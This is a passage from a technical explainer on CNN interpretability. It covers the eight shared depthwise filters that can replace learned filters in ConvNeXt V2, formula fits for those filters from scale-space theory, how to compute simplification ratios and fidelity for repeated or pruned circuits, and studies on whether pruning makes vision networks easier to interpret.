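where $\langle f',f\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching weights and $\bar f$ is the average weight. For example, take a trained filter with three weights, (0, 5, 1), and the candidate (−1, 2, −1) divided by its length, $\sqrt6$. The average is 2 and $a$ is $9/\sqrt6$, so the replacement is (0.5, 5, 0.5). It keeps the strong centre and loses the slight lean to the right.

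In this formula, $a$ and $b$ make the set look smaller than it otherwise would. A negative $a$ reverses the sign of every weight in a pattern, so one candidate covers both a bright centre and a dark one. Adding $b$ to all 49 weights is like adding a second filter that sums everything in the window, so the replacement can use a flat square as well as the eight patterns, making nine shapes in all.

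In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten candidate filters remained, and the second round of removal left eight. A search on the smaller Pico version ended with a similar set.

Many of the eight filters are rotated copies of one another, so there are only four distinct shapes if quarter turns count as the same shape. Filters 1 to 4 each have a negative weight at the centre and a large positive weight one step away, each in a different direction. Filters 5 and 6 are wider first derivatives, one horizontal and one vertical. Filter 7 has a positive centre with a slightly negative surround, and filter 8 is a small Gaussian.

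### Accuracy without retraining

The table shows ImageNet accuracy after Babaiee and colleagues replaced the filters and left all other weights alone.

| Network | Trained filters | Original | 50 candidates | 10 evenly spaced candidates | 8 selected filters | 8 random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 23.4% | 73.1% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.1% |
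| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 18,048 | 84.9% | 80.5% | 1.4% | 79.3% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 27,072 | 85.8% | 83.2% | 3.0% | 81.2% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 76.0% | 1.0% |

The Huge network loses 3.5 percentage points of accuracy when eight patterns replace its 49,632 filters, and Tiny loses 6.3. Huge's errors rise by about a quarter and Tiny's by over a third. The search used Tiny's accuracy to choose the eight patterns, so the results for Huge and HorNet are fairer tests of whether they generalize.

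With random filters, the ConvNeXt networks do no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. This control is easy to beat, because almost any large change to its filters would ruin a trained network. The ten evenly spaced candidates are a more demanding comparison because they come from the same autoencoder as the eight filters. Most of the ConvNeXt V2 networks still fail with them. A handful of typical-looking filters is therefore not enough, and the search did find something that these networks depend on.

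The set also leaves out some spatial filters. ConvNeXt V2 uses ordinary convolutions to cut the picture into patches at the start and to shrink the maps between stages, but the counts in the table cover only the depthwise filters. Each depthwise filter also keeps its own $a$ and $b$, which is one reason the same result can yield three different simplification ratios.

### Training with the eight filters frozen

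A trained network has adapted to its own filters, so replacing them afterwards puts the eight filters at a disadvantage. Babaiee and colleagues therefore also trained networks for 300 passes through ImageNet with the eight filters fixed. The pointwise step can absorb $a$, so training only had to learn $b$ for each filter and the rest of the network's weights.

| Network | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with pretraining | Eight frozen filters |
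|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 79.7% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 82.5% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 84.3% | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 84.5% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.3% | | 81.8% |

The pretrained networks learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures before learning to classify them. Freezing the filters lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point in any row, even compared with these networks. Babaiee and colleagues give no error bars because repeated runs on ImageNet would have been too expensive.

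Eight patterns are sufficient in these networks, but these particular eight may not be necessary. The mixing weights can adapt during training, and perhaps they could adapt to eight other filters. The test with random filters involved no retraining, so it can't settle this. A useful control would be to train the same network with eight frozen random filters.

The gains on small datasets are larger. The table gives results for ConvNeXt Femto.

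| Dataset | Training images | Ordinary training | Frozen filters from ImageNet | Eight frozen filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 80.4% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Oxford Pets | 3,680 | 36.3% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| Oxford Flowers | 2,040 | 66.0% | 73.2% | 77.7% |

The eight filters help most on datasets with few pictures, presumably because a network can't learn good spatial filters from a few thousand examples. The improvement relies on earlier training, since the filters come from networks that had already learned from ImageNet. On the pets dataset, the frozen filters learned from sketches came within three points of the eight, so much of the benefit may come from having any well-trained filters.

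### Formulas for the eight filters

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) replaced the learned patterns with formulas from scale-space theory, which studies how images change as they become more blurred. The theory starts from properties a vision system should have, such as treating all positions alike, and derives Gaussians and their derivatives as the natural filters for the system's first layer. The theory had not predicted what the later layers of a trained network would learn.

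All eight formulas use a version of the Gaussian designed for a grid of pixels:

$$T(m,n)=t(m;\sigma_x)\,t(n;\sigma_y),\qquad t(n;\sigma)=e^{-\sigma^2}I_n(\sigma^2)$$

Here $m$ and $n$ count steps from the centre, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the blur in each direction, and $I_n$ is the modified Bessel function. The last column gives the number of filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny that each formula fits best.

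| Filters | Formula | Operation | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | $T$ minus a copy of $T$ shifted by one step, in four versions | Difference between neighbouring pixels | 674 |
| 5 | $\tfrac12\big(T(m+1,n)-T(m-1,n)\big)$ | Horizontal derivative | 154 |
| 6 | $\tfrac12\big(T(m,n+1)-T(m,n-1)\big)$ | Vertical derivative | 705 |
| 7 | $E-\gamma\,\nabla^2T$ | Sharpening | 915 |
| 8 | $T$ | Slight blur | 4,176 |

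In the formula for filter 7, $E$ has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is about 0.52. The operator $\nabla^2$ adds the values of a point's four neighbours and subtracts four times the point's own value.

Filter 8 blurs very slightly. Its fitted weights are 0.51 at the centre, about 0.09 for each of the four direct neighbours, and about 0.02 for each diagonal neighbour. Filters 7 and 8 together are the best fit for 77% of the channels, so most depthwise filters in this network seem to pass their map on with only slight blurring or sharpening. Some of these fits may be poor. For instance, none of the eight patterns is a cross, so the many crosses in the later layers must have been matched to other patterns, probably often to filter 8.

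Filters 1 to 4 are similarly close to simple shifts. *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors* (2026) points out that a filter with a single non-zero weight just shifts its map. In each of these four learned filters, one weight makes up between 72% and 88% of the filter's squared length. The paper also describes a way to measure how much more than a shift each layer needs, by letting training determine how many weights each filter keeps.

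Lindeberg and colleagues checked the formulas in several ways. In one check, they treated the sizes of a filter's weights as masses and computed their average position and spread. The average lies half a step from the centre for an ideal difference between neighbours, and 0.56 to 0.69 steps away for the learned filters 1 to 4. The horizontal variance is twice the vertical variance for an ideal horizontal derivative, and 2.08 times for filter 5. Another check used smooth brightness ramps. A horizontal derivative should not respond to a vertical ramp, but filter 2's response to one is 29% of its response to a horizontal ramp, so its formula is only a rough description.

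The researchers then fitted the amounts of blur using different error measures and put the resulting filters into the trained Tiny network without retraining it:

| What the fit matches or minimises | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spread, using formulas for a continuous Gaussian | 64.0% |
| Spread, using the pixel-grid version | 65.7% |
| Sum of absolute differences between weights | 62.7% |
| Sum of squared differences between weights | 62.3% |

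The last two rows allow different amounts of blur horizontally and vertically. Requiring equal blur changed their results to 61.0% and 63.8%. The best fit is still 11 points below the 76.7% that the eight learned filters achieve in the same test. The trained network therefore relies on details that the formulas omit, possibly including the small weights near the edge of the window.

Those details matter much less when the network can adapt. Lindeberg and colleagues started from pretrained weights and trained Tiny in four ways, three times each. It averaged 82.79% with ordinary trainable filters, 82.70% with the eight learned filters frozen, and 82.55% with the formulas frozen. When each filter could also learn its own amount of blur, the average was 82.61%. For these runs, they copied the choice of pattern for each channel from an already trained network, so even the frozen versions inherited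 some information about where each pattern belongs.

The learned blur for filter 8 varied widely, with an average of about 0.8 steps and a standard deviation of about 0.5. Blur may be a continuous variable, like the orientation of a curve, that the eight patterns sample at a few points. Letting blur vary hardly improved accuracy, though, so one value per pattern is a reasonable simplification here.

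*Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2026) builds entire networks from Gaussian derivatives at several scales. Resizing a picture then moves the response to the copy of the network at another scale, just as turning a picture rearranges the responses of a family of rotated detectors. Lindeberg and colleagues had suggested, based on filter 8, that such networks should include a plain Gaussian as well as derivatives. Adding one helped on a dataset of resized photographs, but Perzanowski and Lindeberg report only that it is sometimes beneficial.

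### What the mixing layers still determine

For each channel, the spatial step in these networks can now be described by one of eight known operations and two numbers. This explains how the step changes the channel's map, but not what the map represents. Suppose two channels both use filter 5, but one receives a map of where there is fur and the other a map of where there is sky. The first will mark the left and right edges of furry areas, and the second will mark the left and right edges of the sky. They detect different things, so someone studying the network still has to understand two units.

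*Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) gives some evidence of how varied these maps are. It compared units in later layers of a 26-layer network with labelled concepts. Units after the depthwise step matched parts and objects, while those after the pointwise step matched only textures. But a depthwise filter works on one map at a time, so any information it has about an object must come from mixing in earlier layers.

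Mixing can also produce orientations that none of the eight filters has. The derivative of an image in direction $\varphi$ is

$$\partial_\varphi=\cos\varphi\;\partial_x+\sin\varphi\;\partial_y$$

so a horizontal and a vertical derivative are enough for an edge at any angle, if both act on the same map. In a depthwise layer they act on different channels. Lindeberg and colleagues therefore warn that this describes what the whole population of filters makes possible, and not what any particular unit does. For second derivatives at every angle, the set also lacks a diagonal component, and they propose testing a ninth filter to supply it.

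Freezing the mixing (pointwise) weights lowers accuracy far more than freezing the spatial filters. When Babaiee and colleagues froze the pointwise weights of a network trained on food photographs and retrained the rest on the same photographs, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6%. They think the frozen weights make it hard for training to find matching values for the others. The drop doesn't show that the mixing weights are specialised to a dataset, because specialised weights should still work on the dataset they were trained on.

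For rotated copies, the symmetry rule for kernels now splits into two conditions:

$$K_{T(c)}=T\,K_c,\qquad W_{T(c)\,T(o)}=W_{co}$$

The spatial filters of two copies must be rotated versions of each other, and their mixing weights must match. Filters 1 to 4 roughly meet the first condition for 90-degree rotations. Ten curve detectors spaced 36 degrees apart could not meet that condition with these eight filters, so their orientations would have to come largely from the mixing weights. To find such a family, a researcher would have to match corresponding channels among millions of weights that have no spatial pattern to look at.

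## How is a simplification ratio calculated?

A simplification ratio is the number of parts before a reduction divided by the number after it:

$$R=\frac{N_{\text{before}}}{N_{\text{after}}}$$

The result depends heavily on what one counts as a part. Four kinds of part are useful for repeated circuits:

- Units: a family of ten curve detectors counts as ten units before the reduction, and as one afterwards if a single description covers them all.
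- Connections: these are the kernels between units. Two kernels count as one if a stated rule, such as a quarter turn, produces one from the other.
- Free weights: these are the numbers that someone would have to write down before the rules could supply the rest.
- Total description length: this is the number of bits needed to write down everything, including the rules and any exceptions to them.

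### Ideal families

Suppose an ideal family of $n$ copies feeds another ideal family of $n$ copies, and a group of $n$ transformations relates the copies in each. There are $2n$ units and $n^2$ kernels. Let $a_g$ be the earlier unit that results from applying transformation $g$ to the first unit $a$, and let $b_h$ be the later unit that results from applying $h$ to $b$. The symmetry rule for kernels then gives

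$$K_{a_g\to b_h}=g\,K_{a\to b_{g^{-1}h}}$$

The kernel therefore depends only on the relative transformation $g^{-1}h$, apart from a rotation of the grid. There are $n$ relative transformations, and so $n$ distinct kernels. The number of units falls from $2n$ to 2 and the number of kernels from $n^2$ to $n$, an $n$-fold reduction in both cases.

Other circuits have different ratios for the same $n$. The family of line detectors in the third row has only $n/2$ members because a line looks the same after half a turn.

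| Circuit | Units | Kernels |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ copies feed $n$ copies | $2n\to2$, $n$-fold | $n^2\to n$, $n$-fold |
| One invariant unit feeds $n$ copies | $n+1\to2$, $(n+1)/2$-fold | $n\to1$, $n$-fold |
| $n/2$ line detectors feed $n$ curve detectors | $3n/2\to2$, $3n/4$-fold | $n^2/2\to n/2$, $n$-fold |
| $n$ exact duplicates feed $n$ exact duplicates | $2n\to2$, $n$-fold | $n^2\to1$, $n^2$-fold |

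Merging ten duplicates in each layer would reduce 100 kernels to one, but ten rotated copies in each layer would still require ten kernels. Applying the formula for duplicates to rotated copies would therefore overstate the reduction factor tenfold.

When two kinds of variation overlap, $n$ is the number of different detectors rather than the number of labels. The colour-contrast units have 48 labels but only 24 different detectors, so $n$ is 24.

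### Four early and four later curve detectors

Olah and colleagues picked out a circuit of curve detectors oriented at quarter turns. It has 8 units and 16 kernels, which contain 400 weights in total if each kernel is 5×5.

With rotation alone, $n=4$. One early and one later detector represent the 8 units, and four kernels represent the 16 kernels between them. The four are $S$ (same orientation), $O$ (opposite orientation), and $Q$ and $P$ (a quarter turn in either direction). These four kernels have 100 weights in total, so the numbers of units, kernels and weights each fall by a factor of four.

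An ideal curve is also symmetrical about its middle, which allows a further reduction. Let $m$ be a left-right flip, which leaves upward and downward curves unchanged and swaps left and right ones.

1. $P$ is the mirror image of $Q$, or $P=mQ$, so three kernels are enough.
2. $S$ connects upward to upward, and $O$ connects upward to downward. The flip changes none of these detectors, so $S=mS$ and $O=mO$.
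3. In a symmetrical 5×5 grid, the two right-hand columns repeat the two left-hand ones. That leaves three columns of five, or 15 free weights, in each of $S$ and $O$.
4. $Q$ doesn't have to be symmetrical, so it keeps all 25. The total is 15 + 15 + 25 = 55.

| Part | Original | With rotation | With rotation and mirror symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 | 2 (4-fold) | 2 (4-fold) |
| Kernels | 16 | 4 (4-fold) | 3 (5.3-fold) |
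| Weights | 400 | 100 (4-fold) | 55 (7.3-fold) |

Symmetry leaves 55 weights, five more than the 50 we would get by dividing by eight, the number of rotations and reflections of a square. The extra five come from the middle columns of $S$ and $O$. A flip leaves the ten weights in these columns in place, so it doesn't pair them with other weights of the same value.

### Eight filters and three ratios

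Babaiee and colleagues replaced the 49,632 depthwise filters of ConvNeXt V2 Huge with eight patterns, so the ratio for distinct patterns was 49,632 / 8 = 6,204.

The ratio for spatial weights is far smaller. Each 7×7 filter has 49 weights, which makes 2,431,968 in total. After the replacement there are 8 × 49 = 392 weights in the patterns, but every filter also keeps its own scale $a$ and its own constant $b$:

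$$\frac{49{,}632\times49}{8\times49+2\times49{,}632}=\frac{2{,}431{,}968}{99{,}656}\approx24.4$$

Using fewer patterns would hardly raise the ratio, because each filter would still need two numbers in place of its 49, which limits the ratio to 49 / 2 = 24.5. Recording which of the eight patterns each filter uses takes another three bits per filter. If every weight takes 32 bits, this lowers the ratio to 23.3.

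It is debatable whether $a$ and $b$ should count. Lindeberg and colleagues regard a filter's scale and base level as inessential, because later weights and constants can compensate for them. If neither counted, only the 392 pattern weights would remain and the ratio would be 6,204 again. But $b$ multiplies the sum of the values in the window, which varies from picture to picture, so a later constant can't replace $b$.

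The argument is stronger for $a$, because the next mixing layer can absorb it in a simple separable convolution. In ConvNeXt V2, though, a normalisation step between the two layers rescales the channels together, so moving $a$ past it would change a trained network's output. Networks trained from the start with frozen filters don't have this problem because they never have a separate $a$. For the Large version, the ratio for spatial weights is then 48.3.

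To find the ratio for the whole model, we need its total number of weights. MMPretrain's *ConvNeXt V2*, a documentation page for a library of image models, lists 660.29 million for Huge. The paper that introduced the network, *ConvNeXt V2* (2023), gives 659 million, a difference too small to matter here. If a reduction affects a share $p$ of the weights and shrinks that share $r$-fold, the ratio for the whole is

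$$R_{\text{whole}}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/r}$$

The spatial filters hold 2.43 million of the 660.29 million weights, so $p$ is 0.37%. With $r=24.4$, the ratio is 1.0035. Even if the spatial filters needed no weights, the ratio would be only 1.0037. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, using the totals from MMPretrain.

| Network | Total weights (millions) | Ratio for patterns | Ratio for spatial weights | Ratio for the whole model |
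|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pico | 9.07 | 368 | 23.0 | 1.015 |
| Tiny | 28.64 | 828 | 23.8 | 1.011 |
| Base | 88.72 | 2,256 | 24.2 | 1.010 |
| Large | 197.96 | 3,384 | 24.3 | 1.006 |
| Huge | 660.29 | 6,204 | 24.4 | 1.004 |

As the network grows, the ratio for patterns rises because the same eight patterns replace more filters. The ratio for the whole model falls because the spatial weights grow in proportion to the number of channels, while the mixing weights grow with the square of that number. In Tiny's widest blocks, which have 768 channels, the spatial step has 37,632 weights. A mixing step from 768 channels to 768 would have 589,824, and both mixing steps in each block are larger than that.

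The number of units doesn't fall, and probably couldn't fall by much, because the network's designers added a step that makes the channels compete. *ConvNeXt V2* reports that with this step, the channels' activations differ strongly from one another throughout the network.

### Fidelity

A large ratio is easy to get if you accept a large loss of fidelity. Eight random filters also give Huge a ratio of 6,204, but they reduce its accuracy to chance. A ratio should therefore be reported with a measure of fidelity, of which there are several.

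The simplest measure is the share of accuracy kept. Huge goes from 86.3% to 82.8% with the eight selected patterns, so it keeps 96% of its accuracy. But the two versions may make their mistakes on different pictures. The original is wrong on 13.7% of pictures and the reduced version on 17.2%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 3.5% of pictures, if the reduced version repeats all of the original's wrong answers, to 30.9%, if they never get the same picture wrong.

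Output agreement is the share of pictures to which both versions give the same class. From the two versions' accuracies, we can tell only that agreement for Huge is between 69.1% and 96.5%. Agreement is a better measure than accuracy for someone who wants to explain the original network, because an explanation should also cover the original's mistakes.

Activation error applies to a single unit or feature. With $f$ for its original activation and $\hat f$ for its activation after the reduction, one version is

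$$E=\frac{\sum_i|f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)|}{\sum_i|f(x_i)|}$$

where the sums run over a set of images. Another common measure is the correlation between $f$ and $\hat f$, which ignores scale. If the original activations are 1, 2 and 3 and the new ones are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is a perfect 1 but $E$ is 0.9. Correlation is suitable for asking whether a reduced circuit detects the same thing, but not for asking whether later layers could use its output unchanged. The choice of images matters too: agreement on drawn curves, as in *Curve Circuits*, needn't extend to photographs.

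Most methods can stop at any point between no reduction and the largest one possible. A fidelity curve plots fidelity against the ratio (or the share of parts remaining) across this range. The better of two methods has the higher curve, and a sudden drop marks where further reduction starts to lower fidelity sharply. The search for the eight filters produced such a curve for ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, with a bend at around eight patterns.

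The best point to stop simplifying can depend on which kind of part is counted. In Huge, 50 evenly spaced patterns keep 84.0% accuracy, 1.2 points more than the eight selected ones. If patterns are counted, the ratio is 993 for the 50 and 6,204 for the eight, so the eight may well be worth the lower accuracy. If spatial weights are counted, the ratios are 23.9 and 24.4, and the 50 patterns look like the better choice.

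### Minimum description length

A fidelity curve leaves the researcher to decide how much error to accept. Minimum description length offers a way to decide, by adding the cost of correcting the errors to the size of the description. The best description is the one with the lowest total. For a family of copies, the total is

$$L=L_{\text{template}}+L_{\text{transformations}}+L_{\text{departures}}$$

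and the ratio is the number of bits needed to list the original weights one by one, divided by $L$.

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the principle to sparse autoencoders as a version of Occam's razor, preferring the shorter of two explanations that are otherwise equally good. Researchers usually aim for as few active features as possible. The paper finds that this does much to keep descriptions short, but that the two goals sometimes conflict. For example, naming one active feature out of a million takes about 20 bits, while naming two out of 32 takes about 9. Adding 8 bits for the strength of each active feature brings the totals to 28 and 25 bits, so the description with more active features is shorter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also measures how concise an explanation is by the number of bits needed to describe the active features.

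Suppose each weight in the four-by-four curve circuit takes 8 bits. Listing all 400 weights takes 3,200 bits. The template takes 100 × 8 = 800 bits, and the list of transformations takes 16, since each of the eight units needs two bits to specify one of four orientations. If the copies aren't exact and a few weights differ from the transformed template, each exception takes another 17 bits, 9 to identify which of the 400 weights it is and 8 for its value.

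| Weights that break the rule | Total bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 816 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 986 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 1,496 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2,516 | 1.3 |
| 140 | 3,196 | 1.0 |

The ratio falls to about half of its ideal value when one weight in ten is an exception to the template, and the template saves nothing once about a third of the weights are exceptions.

The same calculation can show whether mirror symmetry is worth using. The symmetry removes another 45 weights from the template, which saves 360 bits. Each exception takes 17 bits, so using the symmetry is worthwhile only if no more than 21 weights break the mirror rule.

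In trained networks, it is more likely that every weight differs slightly from the template. The description must then include a correction for each of the 400 weights, but not their positions. Small corrections take fewer bits than full weights, and each halving of their typical size saves about one bit per correction. If the corrections are typically one-eighth the size of the weights, they take about 5 bits each, and the total is 816 + 2,000 = 2,816 bits. The ratio drops to 1.1, even though most people would call such kernels near-copies. If the corrections are typically one thirty-second the size of the weights, the ratio is 1.6.

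A less precise description would restore most of the ratio. If each weight took 4 bits instead of 8, rounding would remove most departures of one thirty-second, and the ratio would return to about 3.8. These departures can be left out only if a fidelity test shows that the network still works with the rounded weights. Olah and colleagues warn that one unit in a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, and that treating it as an exact copy could leave a gap in the explanation.

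### Ratios from deleting parts

The largest ratios for circuits often come from deletion. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* starts from one feature and looks for the few kernels that its activations depend on. For each kernel that could affect the feature, the most successful version of the method computes

$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|\,a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

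where $a$ is the $H\times W$ map that the kernel contributes to a later unit and $f$ is the activation of the target feature. Each term estimates how much $f$ would change if that part of the contribution were zero. The method adds up the scores over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, keeps the highest-scoring kernels, and sets the rest to zero without retraining.

The paper plots fidelity curves for 60 filters in each of several networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-18. The curves show the median correlation with the original activations as the share of kernels kept falls from 99% to 0.1%. Choosing kernels by this score, or by either of two similar ones, worked better than choosing those with the largest weights.

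Ratios for individual features vary widely around the median. In an AlexNet trained to favour small weights, all 896 features in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 when half their kernels were removed, a ratio of only 2. Once a fifth or less remained, some features deteriorated quickly, while others survived with one kernel in a thousand. In the paper's most striking example, 13 of the 12,864 kernels preceding a feature in AlexNet's third layer were enough to produce a highly correlated response, a ratio of 990. The remaining circuit seems mainly to detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre.

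These ratios count only relevant kernels, meaning those with a path to the feature. Kernels in later layers can't affect the feature, so including them would raise the ratio without making anything simpler.

The set of pictures also affects the result. One filter in AlexNet's fifth layer responds both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Pruning for terriers alone gave a circuit that kept the response to terriers but lost the response to cylinders, and pruning for cylinders did the reverse. The two circuits used much the same kernels in the first layer but different ones in later layers. Splitting the pictures at random instead gave nearly the same circuit for both halves. A narrower set of pictures can therefore give a higher ratio, but the ratio then applies to a smaller part of what the unit does.

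Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, extended the method to AlexNet's 1,000 output classes. They scored each circuit by how well it could replace the original output unit. The median circuit needed 5% of the connections, a ratio of 20, to reach 85% of the full network's score. With 13.3% of the connections, a ratio of 7.5, the median score peaked at 188% of the full network's.

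A perfect copy of the full network would score exactly 100%, so a score of 188% doesn't measure fidelity in the sense used here. The pruned circuit does the task better than the full network by behaving differently. The researchers hypothesize that the full network uses inhibition to manage competing pathways. If so, pruning removes some of the interference along with the connections, and an explanation of the original network would need to account for that interference too.

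Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) improved the procedure in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*. They pruned positive and negative connections separately, which keeps excitation and inhibition in balance, and chose how much to prune in each layer. Their circuits use 6% of the network, a simplification ratio of about 17, and are 2% more accurate than the full network.

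That ratio varies widely by layer. In the first layer, where repeated edge detectors are common, the circuits keep about 93% of the weights, a ratio of 1.08. In the sixth, they keep only 5.2%, a ratio of 19. AlexNet's fully connected layers hold most of its weights, so the overall ratio mainly reflects those layers.

Each circuit covers only one class, so AlexNet as a whole is not 17 times simpler either. In the sixth layer, the median connection belongs to 3 of the 1,000 circuits. At least half of the layer's connections are therefore used by at least one circuit, so someone trying to understand all 1,000 classes could delete at most half of them, for a ratio of at most 2. The average connection belongs to about 52 circuits (5.2% of 1,000), so a minority of connections must serve many classes.

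The ratios from deletion and templates can multiply, because deletion removes parts that one output doesn't need and templates combine parts that repeat one another. If $P$ and $Q$ were zero in the curve circuit, deletion would reduce its 16 kernels to 8, and rotation would reduce those to two templates, $S$ and $O$, for a total ratio of 8. This works only if the pruning treats all four orientations alike. If it deletes a kernel from one curve detector but keeps the rotated counterpart in another, perhaps because the test pictures contain more curves of one orientation, the description has to list the exception.

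## What do simplification ratios leave out?

A simplification ratio is based on the number of parts in a network, which matters only if a network with fewer parts is easier to understand. Several groups have pruned networks to test whether having fewer parts is enough to make them easier to understand. These studies are only indirect evidence about repeated circuits, because pruning doesn't replace copies with a template.

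### Clearer units or smaller circuits

As Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) recount in *Less Is More*, Jonathan Frankle and David Bau pruned a ResNet-50 in 2019 and examined it with network dissection, which counts the units that match concepts people have labelled in pictures. Moderate pruning didn't change the count, so the units were neither easier nor harder to label than before. The count fell only once accuracy did.

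Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) found a similar result for InceptionV1 in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*. They removed single weights, whole filters or input channels, then used an automatic score to estimate how well a person could predict each unit's response from example photographs. The correlation between the share of weights removed and the average score was 0.092, which is not significant. One weakness of the score is that networks with almost no accuracy left could also score high, since a unit that responds to one colour is predictable even if the network recognises nothing.

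Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, studied circuits instead of single units. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang searched a vision transformer for a small set of nodes that still reproduces the network's decisions about that class when every other node is held at its average activation. The network has 74,160 nodes, most of which are single internal values. Zhang pruned and retrained the network, and compared circuits that were equally faithful to their own networks.

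| Weights removed | Circuit size, share of all nodes | Ratio for nodes | Ratio for weights in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 15.8% | 0.95 | about 3 |
| 90% | 15.8% | 0.95 | about 9 |

The pruned circuits have far fewer weights, but their simplification ratios mostly reflect how much Zhang pruned, since deleting 70% or 90% of the weights at random would give ratios of about 3.3 and 10. The number of nodes, which are what a reader has to interpret, rose slightly.

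Some of that growth came from the retraining. In a separate comparison, retraining without pruning enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58 points. Retraining also made single units worse at distinguishing one class from the others. A study that compares a pruned and retrained network only with the original can't separate the effects of retraining from those of pruning.

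It is clearer that pruning doesn't shrink circuits than that it enlarges them. Replacing nodes' activations disrupts pruned networks more, so their circuits may have to include more nodes. When Zhang replaced the activations with those from other pictures instead of averages, one 90%-pruned network no longer had clearly larger circuits than the original.

Training a network to be sparse from the start might work better than pruning it afterwards. Zhang cites small language models trained with most weights fixed at zero. On simple tasks, their smallest circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models that had learned their training text equally well. Zhang hypothesises that training can organise a computation around few connections, whereas pruning only deletes parts of an existing one. Testing this would require training the same vision transformer from scratch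 with sparse weights.

### What people make of pruned networks

Merkle and colleagues asked people this question. They trained VGG-16 further on ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, then pruned its convolutional layers at several compression rates. A rate of 2 keeps half of those layers' weights, and a rate of 4 keeps a quarter. For each version they made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced a decision, then collected 37,500 answers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

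In one experiment, people compared two heat maps of the same picture and rated which was more reasonable, on a scale from −2 to +2. In another, they saw only the most important tenth of the pixels and had to name the object.

| Compression rate | Average rating against the other versions | Object named correctly | "Don't know" or none of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unpruned) | −0.017 | 85.8% | 9.8% |
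| 2 | +0.007 | 86.4% | 9.0% |
| 4 | −0.006 | 82.1% | 12.6% |
| 8 | +0.015 | 81.2% | 13.4% |
| 32 | | 81.3% | 14.2% |

Merkle and colleagues conclude that mild pruning is a "sweet spot" that helps explanations, but the evidence is thin. The average ratings differ by a few hundredths of a point, and the raters hardly agreed with one another (0.086 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better in the naming task (0.76), but the gain at a rate of 2 was 14 answers out of 2,500, which could easily be chance. The loss of almost four points at a rate of 4 is less likely to be chance. The convolutional layers also hold only about a tenth of VGG-16's weights, so halving them shrinks the whole network by about 5%.

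Later studies offer some support for pruning. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of a heat map falls inside the object's outline. Both this measure and accuracy improved in a ResNet-18 with 15% of its weights removed and in a ResNet-50 with 25.8% removed, which are ratios of only 1.18 and 1.35. They found no pruning level that improved both in a plain vision transformer. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) also reports more concentrated and more faithful maps after moderate pruning of a ResNet-18.

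In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues pruned networks that label the parts of a scene or estimate depth. They hid the regions that an attribution map marked as important and measured how much the output changed. By this measure, the maps generally stayed about as faithful until pruning had removed around 90% of the weights, though some methods that remove whole filters made them less faithful earlier.

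Zhang found that pruned networks lose confidence when any pixels are deleted, so this kind of test can make their maps seem to mark the important ones. To control for this, Zhang compared each map's results with those from deleting pixels in random order. The map's advantage over random deletion was 0.18 for the original network, 0.14 with 70% of the weights removed and 0.01 with 90% removed. Even a map that passes this control shows only where the evidence for a decision lies, not how the network uses it.

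### Units and weights outside the families

The simplification ratio for one family can overstate how much its whole layer has been simplified. Mixed3b has 480 units, ten of which are curve detectors. Describing those ten as a single family reduces the number of things to learn from 480 to 471, so the ratio is 10 for the family but only 1.02 for the layer.

Finding more families simplifies a layer further, but the unsorted units soon limit the gain. Suppose 60 of a layer's 100 units form six families of ten. Each family has a ratio of 10, but the whole layer goes from 100 units to 46 descriptions, one for each family and one for each of the 40 leftover units, a ratio of about 2.2. The leftover units may also be the hardest to understand, since researchers tend to sort what they understand. *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that not every unit is meaningful.

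If ten of those 40 units each respond to five unrelated things, the layer has 60 + 30 + 50 = 140 features to explain. The families reduce this to 6 + 30 + 50 = 86, for a ratio of 1.6.

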